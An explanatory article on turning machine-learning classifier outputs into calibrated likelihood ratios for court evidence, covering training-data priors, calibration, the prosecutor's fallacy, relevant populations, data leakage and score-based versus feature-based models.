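# Calibrated likelihood ratios from machine-learning classifiers as evidence in court: how they are produced and validated

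## What a likelihood ratio says, and why a classifier's probability is not one

Forensic scientists use a likelihood ratio (LR) to state how strongly a finding supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the finding if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same finding if the second is true. An LR above 1 means that the finding supports the first hypothesis, an LR below 1 means that it supports the second, and an LR of 1 means that it favours neither. DNA laboratories widely adopted this way of reporting in the 1990s. Researchers have since extended it to voice recordings, gunshot residue and phone data, often with a machine-learning classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new items into classes. Most classifiers give a probability for each class, but that probability is not an LR and is the wrong number to give the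 court.

Suppose a car hits a cyclist at 10.40 one evening and the driver does not stop. The prosecution says the defendant was driving at that minute, and the defendant claims to have been sitting at home. Police extract the movement records from the defendant's phone, and a classifier gives "driving" a probability of 95%.

McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues (2025) describe one such system in *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones*. Volunteers carried four iPhones at once through 19 activities, from riding in a car to dragging a punching bag down a hallway, and the researchers trained a classifier on what the phones logged each minute, such as steps and floors climbed. For court, they want a different kind of output, one that compares the probability of the traces under each account. It might state, for example, that the records are fifty times as probable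 if the person was driving as if they were sitting at home.

### Who supplies which number

Call driving H1 and sitting at home H2, and let E stand for the phone's records for that minute. Before hearing about the phone, the fact-finder (the judge or jury) already has some view of how likely H1 is against H2, from witnesses, from damage to the car, from whatever else has come out at trial. Those are the prior odds. Once the fact-finder has taken the phone data into account, they become the posterior odds. Bayes' rule connects the two:

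posterior odds = LR × prior odds

or, written out,

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

where the vertical bar means "given". Odds are probabilities in another form. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 95% is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1.

Suppose the phone evidence has an LR of 19. A juror who believes a neighbour's testimony that the defendant was in all evening might start at odds of 1 to 100 that the defendant was driving. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 0.19, or a probability of about 16%. A juror who found the neighbour unconvincing and starts at 1 to 4 ends at odds of 4.75, or about 83%. The two jurors can agree about the phone evidence and still reach different probabilities because they disagree about the neighbour.

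Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, assigns the LR in the rule to the expert and both sets of odds to the decision-maker. An analyst of phone data has no special knowledge of whether the neighbour is truthful. But to report a posterior probability, the analyst must assume some prior odds, and so implicitly take a position on the neighbour's truthfulness. Lund and Iyer object to this division of labour, arguing that Bayesian reasoning does not support replacing the fact-finder's own LR with an expert's. Gittelson (2018) rejects their argument.

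### Taking the training data's odds back out

The classifier's 95% is a posterior probability, so it already includes prior odds, which are not the fact-finder's. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that these odds come from the proportions of the classes in the training data. If those data contained nine minutes of driving for every minute of sitting, the classifier's prior probability of driving is 90%, before it receives any step counts.

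The remedy is to run Bayes' rule backwards and divide the posterior odds by the prior odds of the training data. McCarthy and colleagues do this with the counts of H1 and H2 examples in their training set. With 95% from a well-calibrated classifier, the result depends heavily on those counts:

| Training examples, driving / sitting | Prior odds in the data | Posterior odds at 95% | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
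| 500 / 500 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 900 / 100 | 9 | 19 | about 2.1 |
| 100 / 900 | 1/9 | 19 | 171 |

The software shows "95%" in every row. In the middle row the evidence is nearly worthless, and an expert who reported a likelihood ratio of 19 would overstate its strength ninefold.

Suppose the classifier gives a probability of driving of about 95% to 200 of the 1,000 minutes, of which 900 were spent driving and 100 sitting. If the classifier is calibrated, 190 of those 200 minutes are driving and 10 are sitting. It therefore gives this output in 190 of 900 driving minutes (21%) and 10 of 100 sitting minutes (10%). An LR of 2.1 means that the output is only about twice as common when the person is driving.

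The division is easy to get wrong because the raw class counts don't always give the right prior odds. Developers often weight the classes during training so that a scarce class counts for more, and the prior odds then depend on those weights. A 900-to-100 training set with weights that fully balance the classes has effective prior odds of 1, so dividing by 9 would understate the evidence. If the developer later adjusted the probabilities on a separate set of known cases, the prior odds to divide by are the class proportions in that set. Anyone checking such a report needs to find out which data determined the final probability. The division corrects only for class proportions, so the result is valid only if driving and sitting leave the same kinds of trace in the case as they did in the training data.

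### Discrimination and calibration

A classifier's "95%" often can't be read as a 95% probability, although the discussion so far has assumed it can. A classifier produces a score, a number that tends to be higher for H1 cases than for H2 cases. Even when the score lies between 0 and 1 and is labelled "probability", it may be far too close to 0 or 1, or not close enough. McCarthy and colleagues therefore pass their scores through a fitted curve before calculating with odds.

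Two properties matter here, and machine-learning practice usually attends to one of them. Discrimination is how well a system separates cases where H1 is true from cases where H2 is true. Accuracy, the usual measure, reflects only which class came out on top, so a correct answer at 51% earns as much as a correct answer at 100%. Calibration is the agreement between the LRs that a system reports and how often those LRs occur under each hypothesis. If a system is calibrated, an LR of 20 occurs 20 times as often when H1 is true as when H2 is true. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, compress this into a slogan, "the LR of the LR is the LR", and an equation that must hold for every value r:

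P(LR = r | H1) = r × P(LR = r | H2)

A calibration check compares rates, not raw counts. If a calibrated system is tested on 1,000 known driving minutes and 1,000 known sitting minutes, and it gives an LR of about 20 for 100 of the driving minutes, it should give that LR for about 5 of the sitting minutes. If the test included only 200 sitting minutes, the expected count would be about 1. The raw ratio of 100 to 1 would not indicate poor calibration, because the rates would still be 10% and 0.5%, a ratio of 20.

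Van Leeuwen and Brümmer show that, as a consequence of the equation, the average LR over H2 cases is 1 for every calibrated system, however good or bad its discrimination. For example, suppose a calibrated system reports only 19 or 1/19. It must report 19 in 95% of H1 cases and 5% of H2 cases, and 1/19 in the rest, so its average LR over the H2 cases is 0.05 × 19 + 0.95 × 1/19 = 1. Because the average is always 1, a calibrated system can give an LR of 1,000 or more in at most one H2 case in a thousand. Otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. A system that gives such values to 1% of a large set of known H2 cases is therefore badly calibrated, even if it sorts nearly all cases correctly.

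Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, or the reverse. A system that reports an LR of 1 for every case is perfectly calibrated but useless. Squaring all the LRs from a good system preserves their ranking, and therefore its discrimination, but an LR that should be 19 becomes 361. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that compare writing styles, where uncalibrated outputs may rank the evidence correctly by strength even though their sizes are meaningless. Correct ranking is not enough in court, because the fact-finder is supposed to multiply the prior odds by the LR.

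### Why a label or an "identification" is the wrong output

Many classifiers skip the probability and return a label. A bare "driving" hides whether the score was marginal or overwhelming. It also contains a decision that nobody in the laboratory is entitled to make. In decision theory the right moment to choose H1 depends on how bad each mistake would be and on the prior odds:

choose H1 if LR > (cost of wrongly choosing H1 / cost of wrongly choosing H2) × P(H2) / P(H1)

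If wrongly placing someone at the wheel is ten times as bad as wrongly placing them at home, and the prior odds of driving are 1 to 4, the LR must exceed 40 to justify deciding that they were driving. The LR from the phone is only 19. A classifier that picks the more probable class in effect weights the two errors equally and takes the prior odds from its training data.

Biedermann (2022), in *The strange persistence of (source) “identification” claims in forensic literature*, makes this argument against what forensic scientists call identification, the claim that a fingermark, bullet or recording comes from one particular source and no other. Biedermann calls the hope that machines will learn to make such claims "machinism". The essay's example is a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote on the answer. The vote doesn't account for how much worse a false identification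 is than a missed one, and the classifier has no way to use the rest of the evidence in the case. More training data would not help, because the data contain neither of these. Biedermann also holds that no method can identify a source from an open-ended pool of possible sources, and that the law does not allow experts to make that decision anyway.

Morrison, Ramos and nine co-authors replied within months in *A strawman with machine learning for a brain* (2022). They agree "wholeheartedly" about identification but object that Biedermann defines "standard" machine learning as the kind that outputs categorical decisions and then faults it for doing so. They point to a growing literature that computes calibrated LRs with machine learning. Biedermann (2022), in *Machine learning enthusiasts should stick to the facts*, answered that the target was only the categorical scheme. The two sides disagree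 less than their tone suggests, since the original essay already concedes that a system changed to avoid categorical statements would produce LRs, as conventional statistical methods do. The remaining criticism is of categorical labels, and much of it also applies to raw posterior probabilities because they include prior odds. Deciding between driving and sitting is a less ambitious task than picking one source out of the whole world, but the points about costs and other evidence apply equally to both.

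*Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* (Morrison, 2022) lists bodies that advocate the LR, including the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes. The international standard on forensic interpretation, ISO 21043-4, followed in 2025, and its clause 6.2 requires examiners to assess the ratio of the two probabilities. But Morrison put the rate of adoption in many branches of forensic science near zero in 2022, and Biedermann cites a survey in which two-thirds of respondents thought probabilistic reporting "inappropriate".

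Clause 6.3 of the ISO standard also allows an examiner to give a categorical opinion after judging that the observations would be impossible if any alternative were true. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’*, argue that this allows identification to return. An examiner who attributes a bullet to one gun has ruled out a few alternatives and dismissed every other firearm in the world without examining it. They acknowledge the defence that "impossible" just means a zero in the denominator of the LR, which makes the ratio infinite. But a classifier cannot justify that zero. If none of 1,000 known H2 cases scores as high as the case at hand, the true rate of such scores under H2 could still be 1 in 400.

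### Reading the ratio as the odds of guilt

The most common mistake with an LR is to read it as comparing the probabilities of the hypotheses, instead of the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. For example, "the phone data are 19 times more probable if the defendant was driving" becomes "it is 19 times more probable that the defendant was driving". Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy, and statisticians call it the transposed conditional. Cuellar points out that making this mistake with an LR amounts to assuming prior odds of 1.

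Cuellar's worked case, adapted from a real one, shows how far off that can be. A murdered man's jacket was missing a zip pull tab, and a year later police found a consistent tab in the defendant's backyard. A shop employee had ordered 5 million such zips for the state, and Cuellar guesses that there were also 500 million tabs of other kinds. A consistent tab would then turn up by chance about 1 time in 101, so the LR is 101, which sounds strong. But if the victim's tab is one among 505 million, all equally likely to be the one in the yard, the prior odds are 1 in 505 million and the posterior odds about 1 in 5 million. That prior is extreme, since a jury would have other reasons to suspect this backyard. The LR also depends on the guess about the other tabs. Doubling that guess nearly doubles the LR, and the posterior odds don't change only because the prior odds fall by the same factor.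 An expert who reports the LR alone leaves the prior odds to someone who may not know which population the expert assumed.

*Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, suggests that experts explain in their reports that the level of support reflects how much more probable the observations would be under one proposition than the other, and that this does not mean the proposition itself is more likely to be true.

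An LR for driving does not address whether the defendant is guilty. The Regulator distinguishes questions about activities from questions about offences, which involve legal concepts such as recklessness and are for the court to decide. Biedermann's essay points out that even researchers move from one kind of question to another, and quotes a framework for fingerprint evidence that starts with whether two prints share a source and ends with the probability that the suspect is guilty. Getting from source to offender requires at least two more probabilities, that the trace came from the offender at all and that an innocent suspect left it for some unrelated reason. Phone records need the same care, because a phone left in a car that the defendant's brother had borrowed could log much the same minute of driving.

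## Stating the hypotheses and choosing the data

The same minute of phone data can have very different LRs depending on the defence's hypothesis. The record of driving had an LR of 19 against the claim that the defendant was sitting at home with the phone. If the defence says instead that the defendant's brother had borrowed the car with the phone still in it, the record is about as probable under H2 as under H1, and the LR is close to 1. An expert has to write down both hypotheses before fitting a model because they determine which examples belong in the data.

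### The level of the question

Forensic scientists sort hypotheses into levels. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* lists four: offence (the defendant is guilty), activity (the defendant hit the victim), source (the blood came from the defendant) and sub-source (the DNA came from the defendant, whichever body fluid it was in). H1 and H2 must be at the same level. "The blood is the defendant's" and "the defendant never hit the victim" can both be true, so they can't be used as H1 and H2.

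*Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions* gives the example of a person whose DNA is on the handle of a knife used in a stabbing. The prosecution says this person stabbed the victim, and the defence says they had shaken hands with the real attacker. Both sides agree whose DNA it is. Suppose the LR for the source of the DNA is a billion, but gripping a knife leaves a detectable profile on the handle 80% of the time and a handshake with the attacker leads to one 20% of the time. The LR for the activity is then 4. *DNA commission of the ISFG assessing the value of forensic biological evidence*, which is guidance from the International Society for Forensic Genetics, calls for a separate calculation at each level and says that an LR from one level cannot be used for the next. The LR of a billion comes from a database of DNA profiles, while the percentages behind the LR of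 4 would have to come from experiments with knives and handshakes.

According to Vergeer (2023), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, source-level hypotheses are adequate if everyone accepts that the item from the crime scene is related to the crime, but the expert should use activity-level hypotheses if that is disputed. The levels don't cover every issue, and *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* advises practitioners to state the issue in words even if it fits none of them.

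The wording of the hypotheses matters even within one level. In *Performance Study of a Score-based Likelihood Ratio System for Forensic Fingermark Comparison*, Leegwater, Meuwly and colleagues state their hypotheses about the person who left the mark rather than the finger that left it. Suppose an unrelated finger reaches a certain score once in 10,000 comparisons. If the examiner compares the mark with all ten of a suspect's fingers and keeps the best score, about one innocent suspect in 1,000 will reach that score. An LR based on the single-finger rate would be about ten times too high.

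### H2 and the relevant population

The prosecution usually supplies H1, but H2 is often missing. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* describes two views of who should set H2. One is that the defence's scientist should. The other is that, if there is no meaningful consultation, the prosecution's scientist should choose a reasonable alternative that fits the best available defence and leaves out as few possibilities as it can.

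H2 determines the relevant population, which is the people or objects from which the finding could have come if H2 is true. Hughes and Foulkes (2017), in *What is the relevant population?*, point out that if the defence blames the suspect's brother for a phone call, the population is one man. More often the defence says only that someone else made the call. The expert then has to decide who could have made it, using what is known about the caller rather than the suspect's characteristics, because under H2 the suspect is not on the recording.

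Suppose a million people could have made a threatening call, and 50,000 of them are men with a Newcastle accent. The caller is such a man, and so is the suspect. The caller's voice also has a combination of features that recordings of the suspect show 80% of the time. One in 50 of the men with the accent has it. Here is the LR for the voice with two different populations:

| Population under H2 | Probability of the finding under H2 | LR | Prior odds, if all are equally likely | Posterior odds |
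|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 speakers | 0.001 | 800 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0008 |
| 50,000 men with the accent | 0.02 | 40 | 1 to 50,000 | 0.0008 |

In the first row the finding includes the caller's sex and accent, which only one speaker in 20 shares. In the second row the prior odds already account for those facts. Both LRs are correct and lead to the same posterior odds, but using the LR from one row with the prior odds from the other causes an error. If the expert reports 800 to jurors who have heard the recording and are already considering only Newcastle men, the posterior odds will be 0.016, twenty times too high. Vergeer notes that voice comparison usually works as in the second row and assumes that the court has accounted for sex and dialect in its prior odds. If the report doesn't state this assumption, the court has to guess which prior odds to use with the LR.

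*Database selection for forensic voice comparison* argues that police submit recordings only when they sound alike, so the population should be narrowed to speakers who sound enough like the caller that an investigator would have submitted their recordings too. This keeps the laboratory from counting as new evidence a resemblance that a detective had already noticed, but someone then has to judge which speakers sound similar enough.

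A reference population with the wrong accent can make LRs seriously misleading. Watt, Llamas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the effects of accent-mismatched reference population databases*, ran commercial speaker-recognition software on recordings of 60 men from north-east England and changed only the population. They scored the results with the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), a penalty that is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for a system no better than one that always reports an LR of 1. Cllr was 0.145 with north-eastern speakers as the population. With 100 Cambridge students who spoke standard southern English, it was 0.427, and the median LR for same-speaker pairs was about a hundred times higher. Two recordings of one Newcastle man seem unusually similar when compared with recordings of southern students, partly because both have his regional accent. The software separated same-speaker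 from different-speaker pairs perfectly with either population, so a test of discrimination alone would not have revealed the problem.

A population that is too broad can weaken the evidence that would help an innocent suspect. Hughes and Foulkes tested southern speakers on the vowel in "hi" and "bye", using as the population either 32 other southerners or a mixture of 32 speakers from four parts of England. With the mixture, support for H2 in different-speaker pairs was weaker by a factor of about 10,000 on average, while LRs for same-speaker pairs hardly changed. The southern population gave more same-speaker pairs an LR on the wrong side of 1 (15%, against 5% for the mixture), but its Cllr was better, at 0.325 against 0.396.

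A narrow population is also easier to get wrong, because nobody knows for certain where an unidentified caller comes from. In an earlier study of social class and age, *The relevant population in forensic voice comparison*, the same researchers found that a correct narrow population worked best, but that a broad one worked better than an incorrect narrow one. They suggest reporting several LRs under different assumptions about the population, or moving the LR towards 1 as the expert's uncertainty grows. Reporting several LRs seems preferable, since the court can see which assumption each one depends on.

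With physical objects, the population under H2 may have nothing to do with crime. In Vergeer's example, a burglar breaks a window and a suspect has glass fragments on his clothes. If the fragments didn't come from that window, they may have come from a drinking glass or a table, so the population under H2 may be table glass even though the population under H1 is window glass.

### Did they share a source, or did it come from this one?

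Suppose police have one bullet from each of two shootings and no gun. They can ask whether the same unknown gun fired both bullets, which forensic statisticians call a common-source question. If the police then recover a gun, they can ask whether that gun fired the first bullet, which is a specific-source question.

A model built for the specific question describes how one particular gun marks its bullets, so its H1 data must come from that gun, whereas a common-source model describes how guns in general mark bullets. The common-source model's H1 data are pairs of bullets from the same gun, for many guns, and a laboratory can reuse them in every case where the same population applies. Leegwater, Vergeer and colleagues (2024), in *From data to a validated score-based LR system*, recommend building an LR system for such work, where a flow of cases shares the same question and method of analysis.

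Vergeer estimates that a system working from comparison scores needs roughly 100 scores from H1 pairs and 1,000 from H2 pairs to support LRs between about 1/100 and 1,000. The second figure follows from the limit in the previous section. A calibrated system gives an LR of 1,000 or more in at most one H2 case in a thousand, so a smaller set of H2 scores may contain no such result. A common-source system can get 100 H1 pairs from 200 objects, two from each of 100 sources. Comparing all 200 with 20 objects from the H2 population gives 4,000 H2 pairs. For a specific-source system, the expert needs about 100 new H1 scores in every case. Some cases provide enough material for this. Versteegh (2024), in *A Quantitative Comparison of the Performance of Likelihood Ratio Systems*, mentions the hacked messages from the encrypted phone service EncroChat, where police may hold a great deal of text that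 is undeniably the suspect's. But a single glove or a short interview provides far less material.

Laboratories therefore often use common-source data to answer a specific-source question. Neumann and Ausdemore (2019) object in *Defence Against the Modern Arts* that such a model is "not relevant to a specific case" in which the source is known. The model concerns a gun drawn at random rather than the particular gun the court is asking about.

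Vergeer replies that police can identify a source without knowing its characteristics. Until someone measures the suspect's gun, it is, as far as anyone knows, a random draw from the population. For a simple example, suppose a DNA trace and a suspect share a profile with frequency γ. The specific-source model takes the suspect's profile as given, so its probability is 1 under both hypotheses, and the LR is 1/γ × 1/1. The common-source model gives that profile probability γ under both hypotheses, and the LR is 1/γ × γ/γ. Both LRs equal 1/γ. The two models give different LRs once measurements vary, because one gun may mark its bullets more consistently than most, and a common-source model can account for that only to a limited extent.

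Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024), in *Common or specific source, features or scores*, go further and argue that the two models concern the same hypotheses but use different amounts of information. They prove that using more information can't raise the expected loss of the best decision. Vergeer's own proofs are consistent with this. They show that, averaged over many cases, a calibrated common-source system does at least as well as the prior odds alone, although a specific-source system would do better still. One condition is that the prior odds don't already depend on the source's characteristics in a way that the LR doesn't account for.

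The proofs concern averages rather than individual defendants. Vergeer concedes that common-source systems built on scores can give higher LRs to innocent suspects whose features are common. The objection is therefore valid for individuals, but the laboratory still lacks the hundred comparisons that a specific-source system needs. Versteegh's simulations found that a common-source score system sometimes works as well as a specific-source one, so the loss may be small. For the two bullets without a gun, the model has to be common-source.

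### Keeping the data apart

The developer of an LR system uses separate sets of known cases: training data to fit the classifier, calibration data to fit the mapping from its scores to LRs, and validation data to test the result. A classifier tends to give its own training examples scores that are too extreme, so a mapping fitted to those scores would be wrong for new cases. Versteegh adds a fourth set for choosing between designs, and the developer can return those cases to the training data after making the choice. To rescale the measurements, the developer must also calculate the average and spread from the training data alone and apply them unchanged to the validation data.

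All samples from one person or object must stay in one set. Suppose 50 volunteers each record 100 minutes on their phones and the developer divides the 5,000 minutes at random. Almost every volunteer will then have minutes in both the training and validation data. The classifier can learn how these volunteers fidget while sitting, which improves its validation results but doesn't help with a defendant who isn't one of them. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage. If, in the leaky test, 80% of driving minutes and only 2 in 1,000 sitting minutes reach a certain score, the LR appears to be 400. If the rate for sitting minutes from new people is 20 in 1,000, the LR should have been 40.

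When a system is trained and validated on pairs, the developer must divide the sources into groups before pairing them. Otherwise a speaker in a training pair can also appear in a validation pair with someone else. Dividing the sources first loses many pairs. A hundred speakers with one recording each yield 4,950 different-speaker pairs. Divided into groups of 50, 25 and 25, they yield 1,225, 300 and 300, and the other 3,125 pairs are lost because their two speakers are in different groups. Small studies often avoid this loss by testing one comparison at a time and removing its speakers from the rest of the data, as Watt and colleagues did with their population.

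Keeping the sets separate doesn't make the pairs within a set independent. If recordings 1 and 2 of a speaker are very similar, and so are 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 probably are too, so the third score adds little. Suppose a laboratory compares 100 measurements of a reference with 20 other objects, giving 2,000 H2 scores. If one of the 20 objects resembles the reference, it alone can produce 100 high scores. The resulting rate of 5% looks well measured because there are 2,000 scores, but it reflects one object out of 20. Statistical methods that treat the scores as independent will make the result look far more certain than it is.

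One source can also dominate the same-source pairs. Versteegh describes a data set with 50 measurements from one source and two from each of 100 others. It yields 1,325 same-source pairs, of which 1,225 come from the first source, so a model fitted to them would mostly describe that source rather than the population. Versteegh's remedy is to use only two measurements from that source as well, which leaves 101 pairs. *Ensemble learning for score likelihood ratios under the common source problem* (2023) proposes drawing many smaller data sets of independent pairs, fitting a system to each and combining their outputs. In its experiments, this gave misleading LRs less often than a single system fitted to all pairs.

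Leakage can also occur within a pair of recordings. Watt and colleagues had one recording per speaker, so they cut each recording in half and compared the halves, which share a microphone, a room and the speaker's mood. These similarities probably explain much of the software's perfect separation of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. Recordings in real cases may be months apart, and Watt and colleagues warn that their LRs are higher than casework would give.

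### When there are too few data like the case

The most direct remedy is to collect more data. Watt and colleagues cite Morrison's argument for gathering recordings for individual cases if necessary. The data then match the question, but the case takes longer and whoever instructed the expert has to pay. It can also be hard to recruit enough suitable speakers, such as 100 people who speak a rare dialect and are willing to shout down a bad phone line.

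Simulation is quicker. Researchers can stage the disputed events, as *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions* does with a scenario based on the Idaho prosecution of Bryan Kohberger. They can also degrade clean recordings until they resemble the one in the case, or generate measurements from a statistical model. But simulated data contain only the variation that researchers thought to include. Versteegh draws sources from a normal distribution and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption for real populations. The assumption matters most in the tails of the distribution, where large LRs come from.

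An expert can adapt existing data by borrowing from a neighbouring population, or by training the classifier on a large general collection and saving the few case-like examples for calibration. The second option makes sense because calibration, which maps a single score to an LR, needs far fewer examples than training a classifier. The effect of borrowing is harder to predict. When Watt and colleagues added all 100 southern speakers to the north-eastern population, Cllr rose from 0.145 to 0.218 and the typical same-speaker LR barely changed. When they added only 60, Cllr was 0.198, but same-speaker LRs fell by about a factor of ten. Without some case-like examples for testing, an expert who borrows data can't assume that the error is small or know its direction.

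The last choice is to report no number. Boonstra and colleagues prove that ignoring a finding can't improve decisions on average, but their theorem assumes that the probabilities are right, and the expert can't check this when data are scarce. Vergeer warns that a badly calibrated system can leave the court worse off than the prior odds alone. For voices, *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) allows a verbal scale of support instead of a number, provided that the examiner explains the reasoning, the empirical basis and the uncertainty. This keeps a useful finding from being lost, but an examiner who calls the support "moderate" has still estimated how common such voices are, and the other side has no data to test that estimate against.

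## Modelling the features or a comparison score

Once the hypotheses and data are settled, the expert has to decide what to model. Suppose a burglar broke a window and police find a glass fragment on a suspect's jacket. The laboratory measures the chemical composition of the fragment (x) and of the window (y). A feature-based system models these measurements directly. A score-based system first reduces them to a single number s, usually a measure of how much they differ, and models how often that number occurs in pairs from the same source and in pairs from different sources:

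feature-based LR = P(x, y | H1) / P(x, y | H2)

score-based LR = P(s | H1) / P(s | H2)

For continuous measurements, P stands for a probability density, the height of the curve at that value. The score is much easier to model than the features. A laboratory that measures 18 elements must describe how all 18 vary together to use the first formula, but needs only two curves for the score to use the second. But two pairs of items can have the same score even when one pair is much stronger evidence than the other.

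### The two-level model

The standard feature-based model for continuous measurements describes variation between and within sources. When the sources are glass windows, each window has its own average composition, which the model treats as drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σb. Repeated measurements of one window vary around its average with standard deviation σw, because glass is not perfectly uniform and instruments are not perfectly precise. Speaker-recognition researchers call this model probabilistic linear discriminant analysis.

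If the window's measurement is equally probable under both hypotheses, the feature-based LR simplifies to

LR = P(x | y, H1) / P(x | H2)

Under H1, the window's measurement y helps to predict the fragment's measurement x. With one measurement of each, the model gives x a normal distribution with mean μ + w(y − μ) and variance σw²(1 + w), where w = σb² / (σb² + σw²). When windows differ much more than repeated measurements of the same window do, w is close to 1 and x is likely to be close to y. Under H2, the window is irrelevant, and x has mean μ and variance σb² + σw².

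The numerator of the ratio represents how well the fragment agrees with the window (similarity), and the denominator represents how common such a fragment is in the relevant population (typicality).

### Agreement on common and rare values

Suppose the laboratory measures one element, for which windows average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and repeated measurements of one window have a standard deviation of 1. In one case the window measures 100 and the fragment 101. In another they measure 130 and 131, values that few windows have.

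| Window | Fragment | Similarity (density under H1) | Typicality (density under H2) | Feature-based LR | LR from the difference alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 0.22 | 0.040 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| 130 | 131 | 0.19 | 0.00034 | 540 | 7.8 |

The items agree about equally well in both cases, but a fragment at 131 is over a hundred times less common than one at 101. A score based only on the difference gives both cases the same LR. Differences have a standard deviation of about 1.4 for fragments from the same window and 14.2 for fragments from different windows, so a difference of 1 is about 7.8 times as probable under H1. This LR is about 70 times too low for the rare glass and 40% too high for the common glass. The second error works against an innocent suspect who happens to have common glass on a jacket.

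### How far scores miss the full ratio

Morrison and Enzinger (2018) concluded that a score without typicality does not give an appropriate LR. Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios*, had already tested this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates artificial cases by random draws. Because the researcher chooses the distributions in a simulation, they can calculate the true LR, which is unknown in real casework.

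Morrison's population had 1,000 sources with a standard deviation of 2 between sources and about 1 within them. One simulated suspect had an average of 0, the same as the population, and the other had an average of 2. Morrison compared each suspect with 41 offender measurements, up to 2 units away on either side. For the suspect at 2, an offender measurement of 4 has a true LR of about 1.5, because values near 4 are uncommon. A measurement of 0 is equally far from the suspect but has a true LR of about 0.3. A score based on the difference gives an LR of about 0.5 for both, so for the measurement of 4 it turns weak support for H1 into weak support for H2.

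Each method learned from 100 sources with 30 measurements each, and Morrison repeated the exercise with 100 such samples. These are the median errors:

| Method | Error in log10 LR | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based model | 0.050 | 1.1 |
| Score with similarity and typicality, three better conversions to an LR | 0.072 to 0.124 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Score from the difference only | 0.192 | 1.6 |
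| Score from similarity only | 0.204 | 1.6 |
| Score with similarity and typicality, converted with normal curves | 0.281 and 0.552 | 1.9 and 3.6 |

For the scores with typicality, Morrison treated the feature-based model's output as a score that still needed converting to an LR. The last row shows that a bad conversion did more damage here than leaving out typicality. Normal curves fitted these scores badly because those for pairs from different sources were extremely skewed. But even a perfect conversion cannot restore typicality to a score that lacks it, because all pairs with the same score get the same LR.

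The simulation favours the feature-based model because that model assumes normal distributions and the simulated data were normally distributed. Morrison acknowledges that nobody would normally use a score for data this simple. When Morrison presented the work at a conference in 2014, someone suggested that a score without typicality might do better on complicated data, where typicality is hard to model.

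In *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence*, Garton, Ommen and Carriquiry (2020) found much larger gaps between score-based and true LRs but were less worried by them. They compared an item with one known source, using the squared difference as the score. In about a fifth of the cases where H2 was true, the score-based LR was more than 20,000 times the true LR. But in most of these cases both LRs strongly supported H2. In their most extreme example, the two LRs differ by a factor of 3 × 10^19, but both are below 10^-20, so no juror would treat them differently.

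To see how often the choice would matter, they sorted the LRs into bands a factor of ten wide, such as "moderate" for 10 to 100. With measurement error a tenth as large as the variation between sources, and a known source that was average for the population, the two LRs fell in the same band in 87% of H1 cases and 69% of H2 cases. With error a hundredth as large as that variation, the figures rose to 93% and 96%, so using a score changed the band less often when the measurements separated sources well.

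### Is the score simply less information?

Boonstra and colleagues agree that the two kinds of LR differ but deny that either is wrong. In the glass example, 7.8 is the correct LR for someone who knows only that the measurements differ by 1. If that person then learns that the window measures 130, the LR should rise to 540, because the new information changes the strength of the evidence.

Their example asks whether two people are siblings. A simple score counts how many gene variants the two share at 10 places in their DNA, while a full calculation also considers how common those variants are. In 10,000 simulated cases, switching from the count to the full profiles tended to move the LR towards the truth, though not every time. They add that a newer DNA kit covers 13 more places, so a calculation that used all the features of the older kit now uses only some of those available. In their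 view, almost every LR is therefore based on a reduced version of the evidence.

They also show that large corrections in the wrong direction must be rare. If H2 is true, the probability that the full measurements would multiply the score-based LR by t or more is at most 1/t. So among innocent suspects whose glass differs from the window by 1, the full measurements would raise the LR from 7.8 to 540 or more for at most about 1 in 70.

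That limit does not protect an innocent suspect whose score-based LR is too high. Garton and colleagues point out that when H2 is true but the score-based LR is very large, their results put no lower bound on the full LR. A laboratory can only check that such large values are rare in cases where H2 is known to be true.

Vergeer's 2023 paper turns the argument about information into a ranking. From best to worst expected performance, the order is:

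1. a feature-based system
2. an anchored score-based system, which fixes one item's measurements and models the scores that other items would get against it
3. an ordinary score-based system
4. the prior odds alone

The order holds within common-source systems and within specific-source systems, and ties are possible. The proof uses a strictly proper scoring rule, a way of marking probabilities that gives the best expected mark only to the correct probability. For any set of measurements, the correct probability of H1 given those measurements earns the best expected mark. A probability based on the score can earn an equal mark but not a better one, because the score is calculated from the measurements. Since this holds for every set of measurements, it also holds on average. The other steps in the ranking follow the same way.

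Methods that perform better tend to need more data. An anchored score needs enough pairs that resemble the anchor. With one measured variable divided into 50 ranges, Vergeer estimates that this takes about 5,000 sources, each measured twice, compared with about 220 objects for an ordinary common-source score. A common-source feature-based system is the exception because it performs well and a laboratory can reuse its data, although the amount of data it needs grows quickly with the number of features.

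The ranking assumes that every system is calibrated and starts from the same measurements. When Morrison anchored scores on the suspect, the median error was 0.204, slightly worse than for plain differences. Morrison judged the systems by their distance from the true LR rather than by a scoring rule, and had only 30 scores from the suspect to model H1. A score-based system can also perform better than a feature-based model if the score uses all the elements in the glass and the model can include only a few.

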